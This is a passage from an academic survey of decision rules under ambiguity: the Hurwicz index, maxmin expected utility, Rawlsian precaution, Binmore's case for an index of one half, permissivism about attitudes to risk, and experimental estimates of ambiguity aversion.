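The best-known argument from hedging concerns sets of priors. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) describe two urns of 100 balls each. Urn A has 50 red balls and 50 black ones, while urn B has red and black balls in unknown proportions. People are typically indifferent between red and black in each urn but prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B, another case of ambiguity aversion. They might also prefer a coin toss between the two bets on urn B to either bet alone, because the toss would give them exactly a one-half chance of winning.

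In the theorem, an option assigns a lottery with known probabilities to each state, and a guarantee is an option that assigns the same lottery to every state. There are six axioms:

- Ordering: the ranking covers all options and is transitive.
- Continuity: if f ranks above g and g above h, some mixtures of f and h rank above g and others below it.
- Monotonicity: if f is at least as good as g in every state, then f ranks at least as high.
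- Certainty independence: mixing two options with the same guarantee, in the same proportion, does not change how they rank.
- Uncertainty aversion: if two options tie, any mixture of them ranks at least as high as either.
- Non-degeneracy: the person is not indifferent between all options.

Uncertainty aversion extends the convexity axiom to mixtures in any proportion. Gilboa and Schmeidler restrict the usual independence axiom to cases where the third option, mixed into both options being compared, is a guarantee, because any other third option could hedge one of them and not the other.

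Gilboa and Schmeidler, who published the theorem in 1989, proved that anyone who satisfies these axioms has a utility function and exactly one closed, convex set of priors C such that

f ≽ g if and only if the lowest expected utility of f over C is at least that of g.

The proof has four main steps.

1. Every option ties with some guarantee. Let the utility of that guarantee be the option's score.
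2. By certainty independence, adding a constant to an option's utility in every state adds the same constant to its score. Multiplying all its utilities by a positive number multiplies the score by that number.
3. The score of an even mixture is at least the average of the two scores. If the two options tie, this is uncertainty aversion itself. If they do not, add a constant to the lower one to make them tie, apply the axiom, and subtract the constant's share again.
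4. For each option there is then a probability distribution that makes its expected utility equal to its score, without making any other option's expected utility lower than that option's score. These distributions generate C, so every score is the lowest expected utility over C.

This is alpha-maxmin with an index of zero, but it need not be cautious, because the axioms do not determine the size of C. They even allow C to contain a single distribution, as in ordinary expected utility theory, where a mixture of two equally good options is exactly as good as either.

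The theorem also does not exclude a positive index. The bettor who valued bets on and against an event at 0.2 and 0.6 satisfies uncertainty aversion in those bets, but her values fit an index of 0.25 just as well as an index of 0. The theorem therefore implies that an index of zero can describe her choices, but not that she is a complete pessimist.

### Whether reason requires hedging

Pettigrew rejects convexity as a requirement of rationality because he thinks only a risk-averse person would accept it. Someone with an index of 0.7 gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) a score of 0.7 each and a coin toss between them only 0.5. She would rather keep a chance of the full prize than settle for an expected half. She is irrational only if her attitude to risk is mistaken, and anyone who adopts convexity as an axiom assumes this without proving it. Gilboa and Schmeidler themselves introduce uncertainty aversion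 as one conceivable explanation of how people bet.

The value of a coin toss also depends on when the decision maker assesses it. Once the coin has landed, she has one of the original options, with the same worst outcome as before. Suppose a government must order a vaccine before it knows which of two strains will spread, and each vaccine works against only one. Ordering half of each protects half the population whichever strain spreads, while tossing a coin to choose one vaccine protects either everyone or nobody. If utility is proportional to the number of people protected, the convexity axiom treats the two policies as equally good, although only the first prevents the worst case.

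Some decisions, such as whether to release an engineered organism into the wild, cannot be split between options. Battigalli and colleagues point out that the theory requires only that mixtures be conceivable, because preferences can cover hypothetical options as well as available ones. The formal argument therefore still applies to these decisions, but it depends on the claim that the decision maker ought to like a mixture if offered one. Someone who would rather have the full prize in one state than half of it in two has made no obvious mistake.

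### When the worst outcome is intolerable

The other argument, from the philosopher John Rawls, concerns what is at stake and applies only to certain choices. Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. According to *Maximin rule of choice* (Mandle, 2015), he thought maximin was clearly unsuitable as a general guide to uncertain choices, but found it useful for thinking about this choice because the choice has unusual features.

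Stephen Gardiner turned these features into a precautionary principle in 2006 and added a requirement of realism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists his four conditions for using maximin:

1. Nobody knows the probabilities of the outcomes, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The decision makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
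3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The guaranteed minimum must also be acceptable. On this view, a person who can secure a satisfactory life has little reason to risk an intolerable one for the sake of something better. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, calls taking that risk "unwise, if not irrational". Gardiner compares securing the minimum to buying insurance.

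Catastrophic choices plainly meet the third condition and often come close to meeting the first. The fourth is harder to apply. Hopster explains that it is meant to exclude fanciful disasters, and the philosopher Henry Shue calls it an "anti-paranoia requirement". But someone who dismisses a scenario as unrealistic has already roughly judged its probability, so she is not completely ignorant.

The second condition causes the most trouble. Shue applies Rawls's reasoning to climate change, arguing that ambitious cuts in emissions have acceptable costs, while delay risks the end of civilisation. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) objects that nobody knows in enough detail what a working energy system without carbon emissions would look like, or how to build it in time. It adds that the measures taken to cut emissions may also carry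 catastrophic risks. If so, no option guarantees an acceptable minimum. Forgone gains can also matter a great deal to people in poverty, who may have no satisfactory minimum to protect.

Even when all the conditions hold, they do not require an index of zero. If gains above the minimum matter little, the utilities should already reflect that. Suppose the safe option guarantees 0, while the risky one yields 1 at best and −1,000 at worst. The threshold index is 1,000/1,001, so anyone with an index below 0.999 chooses the safe option. So does anyone who maximises expected utility and gives the catastrophe a probability of at least one in a thousand. The conditions therefore support a cautious choice that almost every rule already recommends.

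A defender could answer that no scale can compare the two kinds of outcome. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes such a view to Jonathan Aldred, who argues that some outcomes are so bad that no potential gain can outweigh them. This would give the best case no weight, but the Hurwicz rule would then not apply, because it needs utilities on a common scale. The view also relies heavily on the condition of realism, because without a limit on how improbable a threat may be, it would forbid accepting even the tiniest risk of catastrophe for any benefit.

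Caution also comes in degrees. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) proposes giving more weight to worse consequences of climate policy and less, but still some, to better ones. She argues that this would usually support the same policies as a strong precautionary principle while taking the costs of precaution into account. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) develops the point for Rawls's own principle, arguing that worst-case arguments are better based on aversion to risk, which can apply even when the probabilities are known, than on aversion to ambiguity.

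### Harsanyi's critique and the defenders' reply

Pettigrew's choice between a guaranteed 1 or slightly more and a rival that yields 1,000 or slightly less than 1 illustrates how cautious maximin is. It gives up a possible gain of almost 1,000 to avoid a loss as small as one likes. Rawls discusses a similar series of choices, one for each whole number n:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 0 | n |
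| Second option | 1/n | 1 |

Maximin always selects the second option. By the threshold formula, a Hurwicz chooser prefers the first when the index is above 1/(n² − n + 1), which is 1/3 when n is 2, about 0.01 when n is 10, and about one in a million when n is 1,000. Rawls accepts that following maximin becomes irrational at some point as n increases.

The economist John Harsanyi made this objection in a 1975 critique of Rawls. He imagined someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job would require a flight, with a tiny chance that the plane would crash. Under maximin, she should stay in New York. Harsanyi thought it irrational to let a decision depend entirely on an unlikely disaster, and he argued that following maximin amounts to treating the worst outcome as almost certain.

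His example counts against other indices as well as zero. If the job in New York is worth 1, the one in Chicago 10 and death −1,000, then under the plain Hurwicz rule she stays in New York at any index below about 0.99. The rule goes wrong because it ignores what she knows about the chance of a crash. If she is sure that this chance is at most one in a million, the lowest expected utility of flying is about 9.999, and she should fly even if she applies an index of zero to her set of priors. Pettigrew's example and Rawls's series are better tests of the index because in them nobody has any information about the probabilities.

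Defenders of maximin reply that none of these examples meets the conditions. The traveller has a good idea of the probabilities and cares about having a better job, and in Pettigrew's example neither option has an intolerable outcome. Rawls adds that his principle for distributing wealth does not apply to abstract tables like those in his series. He argues that in a society that also protects equal liberty and fair opportunity, enormous gains for some people will not depend on tiny losses for others.

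Rawls's first reply answers the objection, but it also implies that zero is not the right index for decisions in general. Someone who uses zero for catastrophes and a higher index for deciding whether to carry an umbrella violates Milnor's linearity axiom. That may be acceptable, but she must then specify how bad an outcome has to be before her index falls to zero. Rawls's second reply relies on facts about social institutions, and no similar facts ensure that a new technology will never combine a huge potential gain with a slightly worse worst case.

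Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, takes a similar position on regulation. He thinks maximin is generally a terrible idea because it is likely to reduce well-being, but finds it attractive under four conditions. One is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, so that ordinary cost-benefit analysis might also favour eliminating them.

### When the worst outcomes tie

An index of zero gives no guidance when the options' worst outcomes are equal. With two states, maximin ranks (0, 100) and (1, 0) equally, although the first is 100 points better in one state and only 1 point worse in the other. Ruling out dominated options does not break the tie, because neither option dominates the other. Such ties are likely when catastrophe is possible, because precautions may also carry catastrophic risks. For example, maximin would rank building and pausing advanced AI equally if both could end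 in extinction and that were the worst outcome of each.

One remedy is to break ties by the best outcome, which selects (0, 100). But this reintroduces the violation of convexity that an index of zero was supposed to avoid. The options (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) still tie, but their mixture (½, ½, 0) now ranks below them because its best outcome is lower. A very small positive index has the same effect, since options with the same worst outcome are then ranked entirely by their best outcomes.

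Leximin instead breaks ties between worst outcomes by comparing the second-worst. It prefers the mixture (½, ½, 0) to (1, 0, 0), so it is consistent with the taste for hedging. But it violates column duplication, because splitting a state in two can change its choice. Between (0, 10) and (8, 0), it selects the first, because 10 is more than 8. If state 1 is split in two, the options become (0, 0, 10) and (8, 8, 0), and leximin selects the second, because the second-worst outcomes are now 0 and 8. If 0 stands for a catastrophe, leximin prefers the option that leads to it in fewer of the listed states, even if the division into states is arbitrary.

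Both tie-breakers also violate continuity. If the worst outcome of (0, 100) falls by a thousandth of a point, the worst outcomes no longer tie, and (1, 0) ranks higher even though the other option could yield 100.

A disaster that no option can prevent raises a further difficulty. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, consider a firm that faces either a recession or a boom:

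| | Recession | Boom |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 0 | 20 |
| Second option | 1 | 10 |

Suppose that every possible payoff in a recession is lower than every possible payoff in a boom. Maximin then ranks options only by their payoffs in the recession. But Puppe and Schlag show that Milnor's axioms for maximin, including convexity, also permit a rule that ranks options only by their payoffs in the boom. The symmetry axiom doesn't exclude this rule because it relies on swapping payoffs between states, and here no payoff is possible in both. If the ranges of payoffs overlap, the axioms and certainty independence together permit only maximin. The formal case for an index of zero is therefore weakest when one state is terrible whichever option is chosen.

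Applying the index to a set of priors avoids many of these ties. Suppose two options could both end in a catastrophe worth −1,000. If no catastrophe occurs, the first yields 0 and the second 10. If the evidence shows that the chance of catastrophe is at most 1 per cent under the first option and 3 per cent under the second, their lowest expected utilities are −10 and −20.3, so an index of zero selects the first. If the maximum is 1 per cent for both, the second option's lowest expected utility is −0.1, which ranks it above the first option at −10.

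## The case for an index of one half

With an index of one half, the best and worst outcomes count equally. A person with this index takes the riskier of two options when, compared with the other, it gains more in the best case than it loses in the worst. Binmore (2015), in *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory*, argues that any other index would be irrational. His argument concerns bets on events whose probabilities are only partly known.

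### An event and its complement

Let l and u be the lowest and highest probabilities that the evidence allows for an event. At an index of one half, the values of bets on and against the event, each paying 1 for a win, always add up to 1:

(l + u)/2 + (1 − u + 1 − l)/2 = 1.

Suppose one bet pays 1 if an event happens, another pays 1 if it doesn't, and nothing is known about the event's probability. An index of one half values each bet at one half, so their values add up to 1. This is attractive because the two bets together guarantee 1. An index of one half also removes the preference for known odds in Ellsberg's urn.

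At an index below one half, the values of the two bets add up to less than 1 whenever u is greater than l. If someone with an index of 0.25 knows nothing about the event, she values each bet at 0.25. If utility equals money in pounds, she would sell each bet for 30p and so give up a certain £1 for 60p.

That does not yet prove her irrational. If she considers both sales together, she refuses, because one of the bets must win and alpha-maxmin therefore values the pair at £1. She loses money only if she assesses each sale as though the other were not happening.

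### Binmore's argument

Binmore imagines a blind anthropologist from Mars at a roulette table where people bet only on low numbers (1 to 18) or high ones (19 to 36). She comes to assign each a probability of ½. Then a new player starts betting on odd and even numbers, for which she has no probabilities. She can say that "odd and low" has a probability between 0 and ½, because it is part of "low". For "odd", her bounds are 0 and 1.

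In general, an event's lower probability is the probability of the largest event inside it whose probability she knows. Its upper probability is the probability of the smallest event containing it whose probability she knows. Mathematicians call these bounds the inner and outer measure.

On a scale where the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst 0, Binmore asks what a bet on an event E is worth if it yields the best outcome when E occurs and the worst otherwise. He has four main premises:

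- Known odds: ordinary expected utility theory applies to lotteries with known probabilities, even if their prizes are other gambles.
- Procedure: the way in which someone carries out a gamble makes no difference to its value.
- Bounds: the value of a bet on E depends only on E's lower and upper probabilities. It rises with them and changes smoothly.
- Coins: if a person wins with probability h whether or not E occurs, it makes no difference whether the same coin decides in both cases or a separate coin decides in each.

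He also assumes that there are enough events to supply every pair of bounds.

The first three premises yield the Hurwicz rule. If a bet on E also requires a coin with probability h of heads to land heads, then by the first two premises it is worth h times as much as the bet on E alone. Its lower and upper probabilities of winning are also h times those of E, so multiplying both bounds by h multiplies the value by h. The only smooth rule with this property is a weighted average, (1 − α)l + αu. The geometric mean, l^(1−α) · u^α, also scales in this way, but it is not smooth near zero.

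So far α can be any number from 0 to 1, and the premise about coins is what selects one half. Suppose the coins are fair and nothing is known about E. Coin 1 decides the bet if E does not occur, and coin 2 decides it if E does:

| Coins | Probability | E occurs | E does not occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 1/4 | Win | Win |
| Only coin 1 heads | 1/4 | Lose | Win |
| Only coin 2 heads | 1/4 | Win | Lose |
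| Both tails | 1/4 | Lose | Lose |

She is certain to win in the first row and to lose in the last. In the other two rows the result depends on E, so the lower probability of winning is 1/4 and the upper is 3/4. The bet's value is therefore 1/4 + α/2. With a single coin for both cases, she wins with probability 1/2. The two values are equal only if α is one half.

The published proof contains a slip. It puts the bounds of the two-coin bet at h(1 − (u − l)) and h(1 + (u − l)), which would make the upper probability 1.2 if h is 0.8 and u − l is 0.5. The formula behind these bounds applies to the two sides of one coin, whereas two separate coins can both land heads. The correct bounds are

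h − h(1 − h)(u − l) and h + h(1 − h)(u − l).

Their midpoint is also h, so the weighted average still equals h only at an index of one half.

### Whether the coins are independent of the event

Even a complete pessimist can accept the premise about coins. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, which has an index of zero, the one-coin and two-coin bets are the same guarantee, because each gives a chance h of winning in every state. Alpha-maxmin agrees if E has an unknown probability q and the coins are independent of E. The two-coin bet then wins with probability

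(1 − q)h + qh = h,

whatever q is. Its highest and lowest expected utilities are both h, and so is its value at every index.

Binmore obtains wider bounds because he requires the coins to be independent only of events that already have probabilities, and E is not one of them. The lower bound of 1/4 corresponds to a case in which E turns out the wrong way every time the coins differ. Someone who is sure that the coins have nothing to do with E can dismiss that case, and the argument then excludes no index at all. The argument rules out caution only by combining the premise about coins with bounds that allow a link between the coins and E.

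Binmore defends the premise by saying it would seem inevitable if E has a probability that we merely do not know. But then the two-coin bet has a known chance of winning, so there is no reason to give it wider bounds. He also wants the theory to cover events that may have no probability, and it is less clear what it would mean for such events to be independent of a coin.

His example of such events is the mathematician Felix Hausdorff's paradox. Apart from a negligible set of points, one can divide the surface of a sphere into three pieces, each of which can be rotated onto either of the others and also onto the other two combined. If a point is picked at random and rotations don't change probabilities, each piece should be as probable as either of the others and as the other two combined. No positive probability satisfies this. At an index of one half, a bet on one piece and a bet on the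 other two are each worth ½, so their values are equal, consistent with the rotations, and still add up to 1. Few practical decisions depend on events like these.

The argument also applies only to a narrow stage of inquiry. Binmore has in mind someone whose probabilities worked well until a surprise made her notice new possibilities, and who has learned nothing about them yet. If she has evidence about the new events, as experts on a particular catastrophe usually would, her bounds may differ from those he calculates.

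Dividing events in this way does not by itself require equal weights. Gul and Pesendorfer divide them in the same way in *Hurwicz expected utility and subjective sources*, but their model allows other indices. They use it to explain why people may prefer one source of uncertainty to another that offers the same distribution of rewards.

### Binmore's other versions of the rule

Binmore had not always favoured one half. *Rational Decisions* already used inner and outer measures as bounds. According to a Japanese review by 井神 (2012), the book allowed any weight from 0 to 1 and used unequal weights to explain the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn. By a theorem of Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, someone who evaluates the lower and upper probabilities separately can combine the results only by adding or multiplying them. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve report in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?* that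 the book defended a multiplicative version of the Hurwicz rule.

Binmore later returned to multiplying the bounds. In a note to his 2017 article on the foundations of decision theory, he calls the geometric mean more attractive than the weighted average because it has ambiguity aversion built in and lets people update both bounds by Bayes' rule. With equal weights, the geometric mean gives the two-coin bet a value of about 0.43 and the one-coin bet a value of 0.5, so anyone who adopts it has to give up the premise about coins that led to one half. It also gives a bet on yellow in Ellsberg's urn a value of zero, because the lower probability of yellow is zero.

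### Expectant utility

The argument so far covers only bets on the best and worst outcomes. For other prizes, Binmore proposes expectant utility, so called because he intends it as a stopgap until more information arrives.

The method treats a prize with utility x as a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability x and the worst otherwise, with a separate lottery for each event on the list. For two events A and B that cover all the possibilities, let π(A) and π(B) be the values of bets on them. A gamble that yields x if A occurs and y if B occurs has the expectant utility

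xy + x(1 − y)π(A) + (1 − x)yπ(B).

The first term is the probability that both lotteries win, in which case she gets the best outcome whichever event occurs. The other two terms cover the cases where only one lottery wins, so she needs the matching event to occur. With more events, the formula has a term for every combination of winning and losing lotteries.

Binmore derives this formula from two further conditions. Changing the prizes for other events must not reverse the ranking of two prizes for a given event, and the utility of a prize must not depend on the event that yields it. He rejects the usual assumption that two events with the same prize can always be merged, because a surprise may leave a person unsure about the prizes as well as the events. He allows merging only if every prize is either the best or the worst outcome.

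This leads to another argument for one half. Suppose the Martian has a bet that yields 0.6 if the number is low and 0.2 if it is high. She knows the odds, so its expected utility is 0.4. Once she notices odd and even numbers, she divides each half of the wheel in two, and the expectant utility of the same bet becomes

0.2 + 0.4α.

Only an index of one half keeps the value at 0.4. With an index of 0.25, the value falls to 0.3, although she has learned nothing relevant to the bet.

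However, this argument depends on dividing the wheel into two. If she notices players betting on blocks of six numbers and so divides each half into three, the expectant utility of her bet is 0.412 even at an index of one half, and no index gives the correct expected utility for every pair of prizes. Under alpha-maxmin, the bet is worth 0.4 at every index and under every division, because "low" has a probability of one half in every distribution she considers.

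Under complete ignorance about three events, expectant utility lets intermediate outcomes count. At an index of one half, it values a gamble with prizes 0.2, y and 0.8 at 0.42 + 0.16y, whereas the plain Hurwicz rule gives 0.5 whatever y is. But expectant utility also values a prize of 0.2 in all three events at 0.248, more than the prize itself. Binmore acknowledges that his premises for this case do not make a guaranteed prize worth exactly its utility. If the prizes include both the best and the worst outcome, as in (0, y, 1), the intermediate one has no effect, just as under the plain Hurwicz rule.

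### Three events that cannot all occur

Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and someone knows nothing about any of them. At an index of one half, a bet on each candidate is worth ½. The three values add up to 1.5, so they are not probabilities.

If the bets pay £1 and she assesses each separately, she would pay 45p for each of the three, spending £1.35 on a certain £1. This is the reverse of the loss that a lower index caused with two bets. She can avoid this loss by considering the purchases together, but the cautious person could avoid hers in the same way.

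No single index solves both problems. The values of the three bets add up to 1 only if the index is 1/3, and with n candidates it must be 1/n. For the bets on and against one candidate, it must be 1/2. Binmore's roulette wheel shows the problem more clearly. Each of four events (odd and low, odd and high, and so on) has bounds of 0 and ½, so an index of one half gives each a value of ¼, and the values behave exactly like probabilities. He calls this result unusual. If the Martian instead considers each of the 36 numbers, each has the same bounds and the same value of ¼, so the values add up to 9.

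### Whether one half is neutral

In a choice with two states, an index of one half gives the same scores as the Laplace rule. With three states they can disagree in either direction:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Hurwicz score at ½ | Laplace average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on state 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Guaranteed 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bet against state 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
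| Guaranteed 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With an index of one half, the Hurwicz rule ranks the bet on state 1 above a guaranteed 0.4, while the Laplace rule ranks it below. The Hurwicz rule ranks the bet against state 1 below a guaranteed 0.6, while the Laplace rule ranks it above. Someone who treats the states as equally probable would therefore consider an index of one half too optimistic about the first bet and too pessimistic about the second.

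Using an index of one half amounts to acting as though each option had an even chance of its best and its worst outcome. This resembles the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally probable when there is no reason to favour one. But the Hurwicz rule applies the idea to each option's two extremes, while the Laplace rule applies it to the states. The Hurwicz version cannot come from a single set of probabilities, because the bets on the three states would require each state to have a probability of one half, and the total would exceed one.

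There is a defence of equal weights that does not mention probability. Suppose we replace every utility with its negative, so that the best outcomes become the worst. It seems reasonable that the ranking of options should then reverse. The score of an option with best utility M and worst utility m changes from αM + (1 − α)m to

−[αm + (1 − α)M].

This reverses the ranking in every case only if α is one half. So an index of one half is neutral between good and bad outcomes, in a sense that does not depend on how anyone divides the states. The Laplace rule is also neutral in this sense, and it treats the states alike. The defence does not explain why a rational person must be neutral between good and bad outcomes when she does not know the odds.

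When the evidence gives a range of probabilities, choosing the midpoint is not neutral in every respect either. Suppose a risky option leads to either a fixed gain or a catastrophe, and experts put the chance of catastrophe between one in a million and one in ten. An index of one half treats that chance as about 5 per cent, a figure that comes almost entirely from the highest estimate. If the highest estimate falls to one in a hundred, the midpoint falls to about 0.5 per cent, but lowering the lowest estimate to zero makes almost no difference. On a logarithmic scale, which people often use for small probabilities, the midpoint of the original range is only about 3 in 10,000.

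### Why caution may still be reasonable

A defender of one half may say that a lower index counts the badness of outcomes twice, because their utilities already measure it. The cautious person can reply that those utilities come from lotteries with known probabilities, so they need not reflect how she feels about risking something important when nobody knows the odds.

She can also reject the requirement that the values of complementary bets add up to 1. The bets hedge each other, so a person who dislikes unknown odds has a reason to value the pair at more than the two bets' separate values combined. In *Rationality of Belief* (2007), Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler argue that Savage's axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for rationality. If they are right, violating those axioms is not enough to show that her caution is a mistake.

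Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, takes a middle position. He agrees with critics that existing theories of ambiguity aversion do not explain why the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn would be rational. But he argues that a rational person seeks robust choices instead of trying to avoid ambiguity, and that what counts as robust depends on the context, so she may legitimately violate standard requirements of consistency between choices. On this view, she would not be irrational merely because she lacked a fixed index for all her decisions.

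## The case that the index is a matter of attitude

If rationality requires neither an index of zero nor an index of one half, it may not require any particular index. Two people with the same evidence and the same utilities could then choose differently without either being irrational, because one is more willing to take chances than the other. Philosophers call this view permissivism. Milnor's axioms do not fix α, and each argument for a particular value needs a further premise that someone with another index can consistently reject. How much freedom this gives people depends on what the index represents.

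### Optimism or an attitude to risk

The index cannot be a belief about which state will occur, although Hurwicz read it as a degree of optimism and optimism ordinarily means expecting good outcomes. Suppose one option yields 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and another yields 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. Someone with an index of 0.3 gives each a score of 0.3. She weights state 1 as if it were 30 per cent probable when she scores the first option and 70 per cent probable when she scores the second. If these weights were beliefs, she would have to believe that the probability of each state depends on her choice, and that whichever option she picks will probably yield 0.

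Some people do expect the worst. Schwarz points out that a person might like risky actions and still expect them to go badly because she thinks she is unlucky. Pettigrew instead reads the weights as a measure of how a person feels about risk. On his reading, someone with a low index cares more about how badly an option could turn out than about how well, without being gloomy about what will happen.

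The difference matters because a belief in bad luck can be false. If a card player has a low index because she thinks dealers cheat her, and she then learns that the deck is fair, she has a reason to raise it. If she is cautious by temperament, no evidence about the world can refute her attitude. Others can still criticise it, for example because it leads her to make inconsistent choices or because she would reject it on reflection.

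Attitudes are hard to measure from choices because a suspicious person and a cautious one may choose the same way. Binmore and colleagues note that subjects who suspect the experimenter of rigging the bets believe they face an opponent, against whom maximin can be the right strategy. They therefore prepared the decks in front of their subjects and used a shuffling machine. They also gave the subjects a standard questionnaire about optimism in life and found no association between its scores and ambiguity aversion, although earlier studies had reported one. This is some evidence against Hurwicz's reading, but optimism about life in general need not extend to bets on cards.

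Schwarz doubts that the weights represent an attitude to risk either. He thinks that someone who dislikes taking risks values an outcome less if she reached it through a risky choice, so her dislike should already appear in the utilities. A defender of the index could reply that the utility in each cell would then depend on the other cells in its row, so the table would no longer separate what the outcomes are worth to her from how she feels about not knowing which one she will get.

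### Different starting beliefs

Pettigrew is mainly interested in what people may believe, not what they may do. He starts from William James's 1897 essay "The Will to Believe", which describes the two goals of believing truths and avoiding errors. James thought people may weigh these goals differently. Someone who cares most about truth commits herself earlier than someone who fears error.

To apply this to degrees of belief, Pettigrew treats a person's very first degrees of belief as a choice under ignorance. The options are the degrees of belief she could adopt, and the utility of each is its accuracy. Suppose the only possibilities are rain and no rain, and she adopts a degree of belief c in rain. One common measure of accuracy gives her 1 − (1 − c)² if it rains and 1 − c² if it does not. With two states, Pettigrew's generalised criterion is the plain Hurwicz rule. If c is at least ½,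 rain is the best case, and the score is

1 − α(1 − c)² − (1 − α)c².

For an index above one half, this score is highest at c = α. With an index of 0.7, a degree of belief of 0.7 in rain scores 0.79, compared with 0.75 for a degree of belief of ½ and 0.70 for certainty that it will rain. By symmetry, a degree of belief of 0.3 also scores 0.79, so she may start with either. For an index of one half or less, the best choice is ½, because any move away from it lowers the weighted worst-case score by at least as much as it raises the weighted best-case score.

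The pattern is the same with more states. Cautious people must spread their belief equally across the states, while bolder people may favour whichever states they choose. People who start from different degrees of belief can still disagree after they learn the same facts, and Pettigrew argues that such disagreements can be rational. For example, two days after the 2020 US presidential election, he and his friends were following the same vote counts, yet some were almost certain Joe Biden would win and others were much less confident.

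He puts the attitude to risk into the decision rule because it cannot go into the measure of accuracy. On any reasonable measure, someone who already gives rain a probability of 0.8 expects 0.8 to be the most accurate degree of belief, however much she fears error.

Schwarz objects that cautious people would never learn from experience. Besides the castaway and her green birds, he discusses Pettigrew's example of an urn that contains either one green ball and three purple ones, or three green and one purple. Someone draws a ball twice, replacing it after the first draw. The two hypotheses about the urn and the four possible sequences of colours make eight possibilities. If a person gives all eight the same probability, a green ball on the first draw is equally probable under both hypotheses, so she learns nothing about the urn from seeing one. If she had used the known chances, she would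 have become 75 per cent confident that most of the balls are green.

Pettigrew considers requiring degrees of belief to match known chances, which would solve the problem for this urn. Schwarz answers that most learning does not involve known chances. Bold people would also remain free to adopt strange starting beliefs, such as that seeing 17 green birds makes the next one likely to be blue.

This objection seems right about beliefs. Some starting beliefs are unreasonable, and a person cannot excuse them by appealing to her attitude to risk. The objection does less damage to permissivism about practical decisions, because someone who applies an index to a set of priors has already used her evidence to decide which distributions belong in the set. The index only determines how she chooses among options given that set.

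### How to measure an index

In principle, one comparison is enough to measure a person's index. If she considers an option that yields utility 1 or 0 at unknown odds as good as a guaranteed utility x, her index α equals x, because the option's Hurwicz score is α.

Researchers cannot offer utilities directly, so they usually offer a known chance of the same prize instead. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating ambiguity preferences and perceptions in multiple prior models*, described two boxes, each holding 100 balls, which could be purple or orange. Respondents could see that Box K held 50 of each colour, but they did not know the mix in Box U. They chose a box and could win $15 if a ball drawn from it was purple. If a respondent chose Box K, the researchers reduced its chance of winning to 25 per cent and asked again. If she chose Box U, they raised the chance in Box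 K to 75 per cent. After at most four rounds, they had approximated her matching probability, the known chance that she considered as good as Box U.

If m is the matching probability and u is the utility of the prize, Box K is worth m · u at the point of indifference. Under the plain Hurwicz rule, Box U is worth α · u, so α = m. The u cancels, so the researchers do not need to know how much she values $15.

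The method assumes that she has no opinion about the odds in Box U. If she suspected that it contained few purple balls, her matching probability would be low even if she were not cautious. To check this assumption, Dimmock and colleagues let some people in a separate survey of 500 choose their winning colour. Fewer than 1 per cent of those given the choice changed it, and their average matching probability did not differ significantly from that of the others.

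The assumption that an index measured with small prizes also applies when much more is at stake is harder to justify. Milnor's linearity axiom guarantees this, but a person can reject that axiom. Someone who follows the limited-bonus rule, for example, becomes more cautious as the stakes rise. A researcher who tested her only with small prizes could conclude that she was neutral, and would then badly mispredict her high-stakes choices. The prizes in these experiments were worth about the price of a meal, and no researcher can offer a real bet on a catastrophe.

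### Likely and unlikely events

Dimmock and colleagues put their questions to 2,991 members of a panel that represents the US population. Besides the boxes with two colours, they used boxes with ten. In one question a respondent won if the ball was purple, and in another she won if it was any of the other nine colours. The table shows the average matching probabilities and the percentages of people who preferred the known box, were indifferent, or preferred the unknown box in the first round:

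| Winning colours | Chance in the known box | Average matching probability | Preferred known | Indifferent | Preferred unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 24.1% | 18.5% | 21.5% | 60.0% |
| 1 of 2 | 50% | 48.2% | 52.4% | 9.9% | 37.7% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 71.0% | 57.7% | 12.8% | 29.5% |

These answers do not fit the plain Hurwicz rule. In each question the unknown box could contain anything from no winning balls to 100, so the matching probability should equal α every time. Instead the average rose from 24 to 71 per cent. People evidently thought one colour out of ten was less likely to win than nine out of ten, and the plain rule ignores such beliefs.

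Alpha-maxmin fits all three averages with a single index. Dimmock and colleagues assume that people's best estimate is equal numbers of each colour, but that they do not fully trust it. They estimate an average confidence of 60 per cent in the best estimate and an average index of 0.44 (reported as 0.56, because they put α on the worst outcome). With one winning colour out of ten, the chance of winning then ranges from about 6 to 46 per cent, and the index picks the point 44 per cent of the way up this range, which is about 24 per cent. With nine winning colours, the range is from 54 to 94 per cent, and the same index gives 71 per cent.

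The range of possible probabilities for the unknown box extends much further above 10 per cent than below it, so only someone with an index below 0.1 would prefer the known box. The popularity of the unknown box at low odds therefore does not show that people become optimists when a prize is unlikely. The estimate depends on the assumed range, since choices alone do not separate the index from the set of priors.

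### Estimates from other experiments

Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment*, asked 154 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, to make 50 investment decisions each. Each time, participants divided a budget among three accounts, only one of which would pay out. They knew that one account had a one-third chance of paying out, but not how the remaining two thirds was divided between the other two. The prices of the accounts varied between decisions.

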